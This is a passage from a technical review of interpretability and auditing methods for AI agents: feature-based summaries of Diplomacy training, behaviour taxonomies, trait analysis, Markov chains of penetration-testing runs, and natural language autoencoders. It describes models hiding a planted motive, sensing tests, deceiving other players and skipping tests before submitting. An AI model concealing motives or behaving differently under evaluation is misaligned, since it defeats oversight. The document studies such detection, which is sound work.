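One meta-feature combines four features for things such as references to Napoleon and royal titles. All four became more active during training, two of them sharply at step 13, as the agent began to write like an emperor. Yan and colleagues found that groups of features showed recognisable behaviour, but that a single feature often revealed little even when its description was correct.

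These features come from the activations of Gemma, the model that reads the transcripts, not from the agent. The method therefore needs only transcripts, which suits an outside auditor, but nobody can use the features to steer the agent the way Swann and colleagues steered a robot. The decoder for these features reconstructs only Gemma's activations, not a game.

Yan and colleagues also used language models to summarise the games. One model shortened each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed the 36 summaries from each training step into a single 10,000-token summary, a 180-fold reduction overall. A stronger model read the resulting 50 summaries and proposed hypotheses about what had changed. This method captured broad strategy, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany, while the features picked up details of language, such as ultimatums and self-correction.

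### Do the descriptions separate early from late training?

Each hypothesis states that some behaviour becomes more or less common during training. Yan and colleagues tested each one on pairs of 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five. They asked three language models which passage came later, first without the hypothesis in the prompt and then with it. A hypothesis passed if it raised their accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

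Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. For each, they answered yes or no to whether it was helpful and whether they could apply it unambiguously to new examples. The table shows the share of yes answers beside the results from the model judges.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Passed with model judges |
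|---|---|---|---|
| Written summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The experts rated the hypotheses in the written summaries highest, but these helped the judges least. Grouped features did better than single features in both tests. The best meta-feature, which describes the agent correcting itself mid-thought, raised the judges' accuracy by 53 percentage points.

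The 90% is less impressive given how Yan and colleagues chose the passages. For a behaviour that becomes more common, they took the late passage from a place where its feature fires and the early passage at random, so the judge only had to recognise the behaviour. When they drew both passages at random, the average gain for features fell only from 8 points to 7. This is reassuring, but they do not list meta-features separately, and 7 points is a small gain.

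The 21% may be too low. One summary-based hypothesis raised accuracy by 26.7 points, but its printed p-value is 0.65. With the stated 50 pairs and three judges, a rise that large would have a p-value below 0.01, so the researchers probably tested this hypothesis on far fewer passages. Short passages also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because it may take several thousand tokens to show that an agent is offering a pact while planning to attack.

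### Hypotheses that misled people

Yan and colleagues then gave the same task to 32 volunteers. Each was to answer five questions without a hypothesis and the same five with one. The study covered 18 hypotheses, with five pairs of passages for each, and collected 277 responses. Without a hypothesis, people chose correctly 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Some of the results with a hypothesis were:

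| Hypothesis about the agent | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims territory in phrases like "my territory" more often | meta-feature | 100% |
| Concentrates more on attacking Germany | summary | 89% |
| Plays an emperor more often | meta-feature | 83% |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts more often | meta-feature | 33% |
| Deceives other players more often | summary | 25% |
| Writes in foreign languages more often | meta-feature | 20% |
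| Struggles less with the tool for giving orders | summary | 0% |

The average over all 18 hypotheses is also 48%, so overall they made no difference. The 12 from meta-features average 57% and the six from summaries 32%. Yan and colleagues conclude that features that seem helpful may hinder people. The hypothesis about foreign languages had raised the model judges' accuracy by 34 points, but people did much worse with it than without it. The researchers point out that several of the pairs contained no foreign text, so participants would have been looking for a clue that wasn't there.

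The accuracy figures for single hypotheses are unreliable because each is based on only about eight responses, assuming half of all responses came with a hypothesis. Someone who guesses eight times has a 14% chance of getting two or fewer right, and the same chance of getting six or more right. Guessing would therefore give about five of the 18 hypotheses an accuracy of 25% or less, or 75% or more, whereas the study has eleven. Some hypotheses probably do help or mislead people, although answers about the same pair of passages are not independent, and eight answers per hypothesis are too few to identify which ones do.

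Some hypotheses may have failed because of how participants read the question. All three hypotheses about behaviour becoming rarer scored 25% or less. For these, the passage that shows the behaviour should be the earlier one, but participants may have chosen it as the later one simply because it matched the description. If so, some of these hypotheses might not have failed with a clearer question.

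### Two findings that the reward did not show

One feature tracked duplicate messages, which were unsurprising because the agent earned points for each message. While looking into this, Yan and colleagues unexpectedly found that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. A keyword search, which needs no second model, supported both findings.

In a comparison of the two training runs, one feature tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The agent learned to use this tool in the successful run but not in the other. The feature diverged between the runs at step 6, before the rewards diverged at step 9. From step 6 onwards, a classifier using 20 features could also identify which run a game came from. However, there was only one run of each kind, so any consistent difference would have separated them, and the feature may not give early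 warning of other failures.

### Putting the findings into a prompt

The study came closest to testing regeneration with an untrained Qwen3 model. Yan and colleagues had it play France, either with the standard instructions alone or with ten behaviours added, each illustrated by three examples from the transcripts. The additions raised the mean score from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%.

In this test, the list of behaviours is the code and the untrained model is the decoder. A higher score suggests that at least some of the text affected how the model played, but it doesn't show that the model adopted the ten behaviours or that its games resembled those from late in training. The examples contain a lot of strategic advice, and no control group received equally long advice of a different kind. Yan and colleagues could have tested the behaviour directly by running the same features over the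 new transcripts and comparing their activity with their activity in the late-training games.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. The researchers state that they ran ten games per condition and report t = 2.91 with p = 0.006. Those values match 20 games per condition. With ten, the same means and standard deviations give

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{8.06^2/10 + 2.24^2/10}} \approx 2.06,$$

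and a p-value just above 0.05. Moreover, two of the ten behaviours, the focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the written summaries, although Yan and colleagues attribute the whole list to meta-features.

### A fixed list of actions

Labels such as "plays an emperor" are of little use for describing an agent that repairs software. Gao and colleagues built Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy meant to suit any language agent. It has 10 actions, including planning, reasoning, executing and reflecting, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. People defined these categories, so they are not learned behaviour codes. Six researchers worked through 565 sentences describing agents' behaviour, taken from 20 papers, and a language model suggested a category for each one.

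A language model labels a run by going through it turn by turn, quoting the words that indicate some behaviour, and assigning each quotation to a category. The quotations let a reviewer check a label without reading the whole run.

A shared list of labels makes agents easy to compare. SWE-agent and HyperAgent, for example, both repair software. In 100 runs of each, executing accounted for 29.5% of SWE-agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while reasoning accounted for 15.7% and 24.0%. The runs covered different problems, which may explain part of the difference.

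The finer categories can also reveal a pattern within a run. In one failed repair, SWE-agent noted that it should test its changes but could not run the necessary server, then submitted them anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 further runs. An agent recognised such a limit and then submitted in four of the 16 failures and one of the 16 successes. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in three, so the link with failure remains a guess. The pattern would still interest a reviewer, who would not see it from the successful run's passing score.

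Act-ONOMY, like any list drawn up in advance, can miss behaviour that its makers did not anticipate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that papers may emphasise what agents are designed to do and omit behaviour that appears only in transcripts. The duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy, for example, would presumably count as ordinary memory actions under Act-ONOMY. Users can add categories, but only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

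The list of ten actions is also harder to apply consistently to agents' runs than to papers. When two of the researchers labelled 20 new sentences from papers, their Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model and one researcher reached 0.74. Agreement was much lower when another team had a different language model apply the list to runs.

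### Traits that distinguish one model from another

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models have lasting habits that show in whatever task they do. The researchers gathered 345,667 runs that others had published and narrowed them to 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

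The model GPT-OSS-120B labelled every step with Act-ONOMY's categories. Zhao and colleagues used the labels to calculate 211 features of each run, such as the share of planning, how often planning follows reasoning, and whether reasoning comes early or late. A word-counting program added 107 features of the agent's language, such as the share of pronouns or polite words.

A model's figures also depend on its task and harness. If a harness tells every agent to write a plan before each command, all models will appear to plan a lot in it. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues fitted this model to each feature:

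$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$, $\mu$ is a constant, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the effects of the run's task, harness and language model, and $e_i$ is the residual. The researchers then subtracted the task and harness effects. The formula has to include $\gamma$ because some harnesses mostly run a single model, and the model's effect would otherwise be mistaken for the harness's. The researchers discarded harnesses that had run only one model because they couldn't separate the two effects there.

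The adjusted features then had to pass three tests:

1. Stability: the average for a model on a task has to be similar in two random halves of its runs. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
2. Consistency: models that score high on one task have to score high on others too, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
3. Discriminability: differences between models have to account for at least 10% of the remaining variance. This left 79.

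The researchers used factor analysis to compress these 79 features into a few numbers per model. It approximates the table $R$ of correlations between features by

$$R = \Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi,$$

where $\Lambda$ contains the weight of each feature on each factor, and the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ holds the variance that the factors leave unexplained. Two factors accounted for 78% of the variance in the features of action, and four accounted for 71% in the features of language.

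Zhao and colleagues named the first two "planful" and "deliberate". A planful model states what it will do next at almost every step, and a deliberate one analyses what it has just seen before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on planfulness and GPT-5.1 lowest. The other four names are "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist", and some of them could mislead a reviewer. "Responsible", for instance, describes a model that writes words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", even if it also deletes the wrong files.

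The traits contain information that scores do not. Planfulness had a correlation of 0.38 with success, so most of the variation in either one is unexplained by the other. The models' answers to personality questionnaires also had little to do with the traits. For example, the correlation between self-reported extraversion and the energetic factor was 0.07.

### How stable the traits are

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. The two factors for action reappeared every time, and their similarity to the originals never fell below 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the weights are in identical proportions. The language factors were less stable. The analysis found four of them in only six of the 12 repetitions, and between three and six in the others. The absolutist factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61 without the software tasks, and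 the factor had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks.

However, a stable factor can rest on wrong labels. GPT-OSS-120B and a person both labelled 56 steps, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.30. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of the steps and the person in 11. Averaging over thousands of runs removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. If GPT-OSS-120B tends to label remarks like "let me check the file" as planning, models that make such remarks will appear to plan more in every repetition. The language factors avoid this problem because they come from word counts.

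Traits also average over runs, which hides the differences between behavioural modes. Differences between models explain 24% of the adjusted variance in the share of planning, so about three quarters lies between runs of the same model. Some of that is noise, but some could come from a model planning carefully in certain runs and hardly at all in others. For the simulated car, a trait would be a single number for how much it favours the left, which would not show that the car has two ways of overtaking.

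### A state machine learned from runs

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns its labels from an agent's runs and keeps them in order. The agent tests computer security by trying to gain full control of deliberately vulnerable machines. It made 20 attempts on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per attempt.

A language model first reads all the runs on a machine and proposes categories for the commands and their outputs. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and replaces every turn with a pair of labels. For example, one pair might mean that the agent checked the user's privileges and found some it could exploit. Because the model creates the categories from the runs, they can fit the task more closely than Act-ONOMY does, but the categories for different machines may not match.

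The Alergia algorithm then turns the 20 label sequences into a Markov chain. It arranges them in a tree where sequences share a branch until they differ, merges points with similar continuations, and converts the transition counts into probabilities. Two points with the same label remain separate if the agent tends to act differently afterwards, so a state can reflect some of what the agent did earlier.

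On one machine, the chain showed that once the agent had found an exploitable privilege, it took over immediately in 30% of cases. In the rest, it kept exploring although it already had what it needed. No single transcript can show how often this happens. The percentage is rough, since six cases out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 12% and 54%.

The chains are also too large to understand at a glance. One had 57 states, learned from at most 400 turns, or about seven turns per state at most. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced it to seven states by keeping only the shortest paths to success. The result shows how the agent succeeds but leaves out the failures, which an auditor may care about more. On another machine, they reduced 41 states to seven by dropping unlikely transitions and merging states that lead back to one another. This hid the step of reading a crucial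 file inside a group made up mainly of exploration.

### What the chain can regenerate

A program can generate new runs from a Markov chain by starting at the initial state, drawing each transition according to its probability, and writing down the labels. The result is an abstract run, such as "look up the user, check privileges, take control", without the actual commands.

The chain also gives a probability to any sequence of labels, so a reviewer could fit it to 15 of the 20 runs and test how well it predicts the other five. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report such a test, and they leave studies of whether people find the chains understandable to future work.

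The researchers tested whether a chain can guide a weaker model. They stored common commands for each action category, which helped turn an abstract step back into a real command. In the most successful version, a program tracked the weaker model's progress through the chain and suggested one action at a time. The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of 60 attempts, five on each machine.

| Guidance | Ministral 8B | Ministral 14B |
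|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common successful path | 1 | 7 |
| Short written strategy | 5 | 7 |
| Detailed written guide | 5 | 13 |
| One step at a time from the chain | 17 | 23 |

The step-by-step guidance clearly helped both models, though its warnings against repeated actions and dead ends may account for part of the gain. As with the Diplomacy prompt, this experiment measures how well the models perform rather than how closely they match the original agent. The program recommends promising actions instead of reproducing the agent's mix of good and bad ones, so a weaker model that followed it perfectly would skip the needless exploration seen in the chain.

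The methods in this section differ mainly in how much of a run they can bring back:

| Description | What it can regenerate | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Act-ONOMY labels | nothing | none |
| Behavioural traits | nothing | none |
| Meta-features and written summaries alone | nothing | none |
| ATLAS chain | a sequence of abstract steps | none on held-out runs |
| Diplomacy findings in a prompt | behaviour of an untrained model | higher score |
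| ATLAS chain guiding a weaker model | behaviour of that model | more successful attacks |

The first three rows could move down the table if someone turned the labels into instructions, as Yan and colleagues did. As with steering, the best decoder for an audit would be the agent under review. A reviewer could instruct it to "submit without testing", label the new runs the same way as the old ones, and compare the two sets. The result would still be limited by the labelling model, because two behaviours it cannot tell apart would count as a match. Researchers who use sentences as codes for a model's activations can check more directly by comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals number by number.

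## Plain-language text as the code

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary sentences as its code. One language model, the activation verbaliser, receives an activation vector from the model under study and writes a description of it. A second model, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and used it to audit the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

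The verbaliser is the encoder and the reconstructor is the decoder. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, the code is already in English, so the reviewer doesn't have to interpret it, but checking whether it is true is hard.

### Training the two models

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser is given a prompt to write a description, and the activation is inserted at a placeholder in that prompt as if it were a word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

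If $h$ is the activation, $V$ the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ the description, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through a choice of words. Its reward is the negative of the reconstruction error, so it becomes more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use to rebuild the activations.

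Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An untrained copy of the studied model writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be using at that point to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This stage alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

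Much of the measured quality can therefore come from Claude's guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports a replication on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an FVE of 0.61 after the supervised stage and 0.70 at the end.

The objective does not require readable text. The supervised stage sets the style, and during reinforcement learning a penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from its starting word probabilities. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. Even with these safeguards, the quality of the writing declined steadily over training.

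### How informative the text becomes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the researchers check whether the descriptions reveal which. Scores on all five tasks rose during training, though some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

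They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on every one of these tasks. The tests show that descriptions improve with training, but a reviewer who has the transcript may not need a description.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that the studied model could not report on its own. (Their work is not independent, since Mossing helped develop the original method.) They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose, or the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. For these questions, a reviewer could have a stronger model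 read the transcript instead.

Every score improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but two then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One was the test of a text's historical period, and the other measured whether the descriptions mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model solves without written working. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces such information with details that help reconstruction more. In MOHBA, too, details that help reconstruction displace other information.

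### Editing the text

The reconstructor lets a researcher test a description by changing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added a multiple of the difference,

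$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}),$$

to the model's activation at the line break. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. A further experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did.

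Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The experiment would then show that the altered state influences the answer, but not that the state is a belief. The weaker reading is still useful to a reviewer who wants to predict behaviour. A bigger worry is that the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

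### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the audit findings, because the researchers could confirm it without reading the model's activations.

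In another case, a tool was set up to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph was consistent with the earlier answer outweighing the tool's.

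In the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each. A grading model then flagged descriptions that referred directly to a test, and a transcript counted if at least one of its 50 descriptions was flagged. The grading model agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 hand-graded descriptions.

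| Material | Transcripts with signs of a suspected test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4% |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | under 1% |

The coding sessions are from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and the other figures are from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. The 4% is two sessions out of 50, both about designing tests. The share exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion.

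Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. The measure rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same in every one. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt would respond the same way, without the model drawing any conclusion from it.

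The percentages are also hard to interpret as frequencies. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would count 26% of transcripts, and sampling 200 would count about 70%. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions showed. The randomly sampled tokens seldom fell on the passage where the model voiced suspicion, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

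### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive they already knew. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the model that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd habits.

Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA mostly helped the agent connect odd habits to their cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. When the agent could search only the first-stage training data, which contained documents about the biases, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

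The verbaliser was a copy of the altered model, so it had learned from the same documents. Some of its statements about biased scoring may have come from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. This matters little for discovering what the model knows, but it weakens the claim that the model was using that knowledge at the moment described.

### False statements

Many statements in the descriptions are wrong. According to figures that Zhang and Turner quote for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text did not mention.

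They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training. They advise looking for themes, trusting claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and checking findings by other means. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting true ones harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that training somewhat favours true claims. But the effect was noisy, and the test covered only claims about the text, which can be checked against a transcript in a way that claims about the model's reasoning cannot.

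Zhang and Turner tested more severely whether training pushes an NLA towards true statements. They had Claude write false summaries for the supervised stage and then trained as usual. The resulting NLA had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. A grading model judged only 0.7% of its claims correct, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Even in the normal run, the share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. These NLAs were small and much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the percentages may not carry over to Opus 4.6. The experiment still shows that an NLA can get a good reconstruction score with almost no true statements.

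One explanation is that a few words account for most of the FVE. Claude tended to quote the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, the FVE was still 0.67.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully, using the reconstructor of a released NLA for a Qwen model as the judge. Given an activation, the reconstructor picked the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. This could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%.

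The geometry explains why the reconstructor barely registers such a change. Its estimate already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the estimate by 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees},$$

an increase of 0.06, which matches what Denamganaï measured for false claims. Training that rewards a smaller error has almost no reason to correct the word.

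*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar result by altering 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA. Only about 2% of the claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying a state, whether or not what it says about that state is true. Suppose a description reads "about to submit the code, because nobody will check it". The first half might be enough to identify the activation. An auditor would care about the second half, but it could be false with little or no effect on the score.

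Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false statements directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, they had another model act as a judge, rewarding claims that the text supported and penalising those it contradicted. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they used such a reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, and vague claims are less likely to be wrong. The judge also ignored claims about the model's internal state, because it could not check them.

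### A private use of words

Two models that train together could come to use words in ways that no reader would understand. The word "mirror" might give the reconstructor information about the activation that has nothing to do with mirrors. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training, so they found little evidence of private meanings. They expect that enough further training would produce them.

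Denamganaï's results mostly agree. When an outside model reworded a description, the typical damage was 2.1% of the distance to a description of a different conversation. Shuffling the words raised the damage to 15.2%. But one rewording in twenty caused more than 25% damage, even though a grading model judged the meaning unchanged, and a human reader could not tell which rewordings these were.

Dingeto found private meanings in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks where the true content of each activation was known. The reconstructor relied on words that were false. When he replaced it with one trained separately, the share of these words that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Replacing the reconstructor is a good test for larger NLAs too, because the text stays the same.

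A related danger is that developers might reward a model for activations with harmless-looking descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the NLA work, warns against this because the model may learn to satisfy the reader, which would make the descriptions much less useful for audits.

### Layers and cost

An NLA normally reads one layer, and what it finds can depend on which layer that is. For the model with the planted motive, the text from an NLA reading just before the middle of the network mentioned biased scoring. The text from one reading two thirds of the way through named some of the individual biases but not the motive. An auditor who did not know the motive would have had no obvious reason to choose the earlier layer. Bazzani and Mossing give the verbaliser 28 layers at once, which made it more sensitive to information in early layers and about as good or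 better on their other tests.

The computation required limits how much of a record an NLA can describe. Training one by reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing every token of one of the 50,000-token Diplomacy games would take about 25 million tokens.

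Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions, but the best length depends on what the reviewer is looking for. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging over longer stretches helped reveal that a model had invented a fact, until the stretch became longer than the invented passage. But it made it harder to recover a secret word that the model had learned to conceal, because the word appeared mainly at the start of a response.

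### From descriptions to a list of modes

These descriptions are readable, but there are far too many of them to work as behaviour codes. The reconstructor also uses them to regenerate the model's internal state at one token, which is the wrong target for a summary of behaviour because a mode such as "submits code without testing it" extends over many steps. Putting an edited state back into the model can change the next line of a poem, but no one has shown that a description can regenerate a whole run.

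It is also uncertain how much one state reveals about what the model would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several similar methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

A reviewer could try to turn the descriptions into a list of modes as follows:

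1. Choose comparable moments across many runs, such as the point just before a coding agent submits its work, and describe each one several times.
2. Keep the claims that recur, and group them by meaning.
3. Count how many runs fall into each group, and read some of the transcripts to see whether the agent behaved differently.
4. Write one sentence for each group, turn it into a vector with the reconstructor, and add it to the agent's activations in new runs to see whether the behaviour follows.

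Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that other models could cluster or summarise the descriptions, but they themselves counted themes they had chosen in advance, such as references to Russian or to a test. No published work appears to have grouped NLA descriptions into a list of behavioural modes.

The closest attempt groups activations instead of descriptions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) sorts sentences from agents' written reasoning into 12 clusters by each sentence's average activation. The clusters had a normalised mutual information of only 0.131 with separate labels for what each sentence was doing. The researchers therefore referred to the clusters by number and did not treat them as meaningful categories. Groups of NLA descriptions might do better because the descriptions are already in words, but they could just as easily sort runs by topic.

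Text could also describe what separates two groups of runs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a retrained model's activations and those of the original. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models that had learned to conceal one. A reviewer could apply NLAs to the difference between the average activations of two groups of runs by one agent, though this is untested.

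The last step of the procedure may be the hardest. "Submits after testing" and "submits without testing" differ by one word, and Denamganaï's results suggest the reconstructor would turn them into nearly the same vector. Instructing the agent in words, as with the transcript labels, would avoid this problem.

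## What a reviewer can do with an audit summary

A bare list of codes is little use, whether the codes are numbers, features or sentences. A reviewer who reads "code 2: follows too closely" will want to know how often the car does this, in what traffic, and how close is too close. An audit summary must include enough detail for the reviewer to answer such questions without going back to the full record.

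### What goes into the summary

Each code needs a name, a count, typical and borderline examples, and the conditions under which it appears. Typical examples are runs that the encoder assigns to the code with high confidence. Drawing them at random from those runs is better than choosing them by hand, because people tend to choose examples that fit the name. Borderline examples are runs for which the encoder gives a second code almost the same probability. They show where the boundary between two codes lies, which may not be where a person would have put it.

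The counts should come from recorded runs without steering. The conditions are features of the situation, such as traffic in the next lane, that make a code more or less common.

Runs that the decoder reconstructs poorly under every code belong in a separate group. Otherwise a rare behaviour, such as passing on the hard shoulder, could be assigned to a common code and overlooked.

The following sheet is invented. It covers 4,000 simulated runs in which the car came up behind a slower truck, and none ended in a collision.

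| Code and name | All runs | Left lane busy | Left lane clear | Typical run | Borderline run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: passes on the left | 2,392 (59.8%) | 60 | 2,332 | Pulls out 40 m behind the truck and passes | Pulls out, drops back, passes later |
| 1: follows at a safe distance | 1,196 (29.9%) | 980 | 216 | Stays 2.5 seconds behind | Stays 1.3 seconds behind |
| 2: follows too closely | 388 (9.7%) | 352 | 36 | Stays 0.6 seconds behind | Stays 1.2 seconds behind |
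| No code fits | 24 (0.6%) | 8 | 16 | – | – |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,400 | 2,600 | | |

The car's score is perfect, yet it follows the truck too closely in about one run in ten. The left lane was busy in 91% of those runs, but the car followed too closely in only 25% of all runs with a busy left lane. A reviewer can work out both percentages from a sheet with counts, but could not work out the second from a caption such as "mostly in heavy traffic".

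The borderline runs show that the name "safe distance" can mislead. The boundary between codes 1 and 2 is at about 1.25 seconds, so if the reviewer's rule is to stay at least two seconds behind, some runs labelled "safe distance" break it. In that case, the reviewer should rename the code or count the violations directly.

Finally, the reviewer watches the 24 runs that fit no code. Suppose 13 contain nothing worse than sensor noise, seven are abandoned passes, and four are passes on the hard shoulder, all made while the left lane was busy. Four cases in 4,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 0.03% to 0.26%, so the obvious next step is to ask for several thousand more runs with a busy left lane.

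### Selected clips

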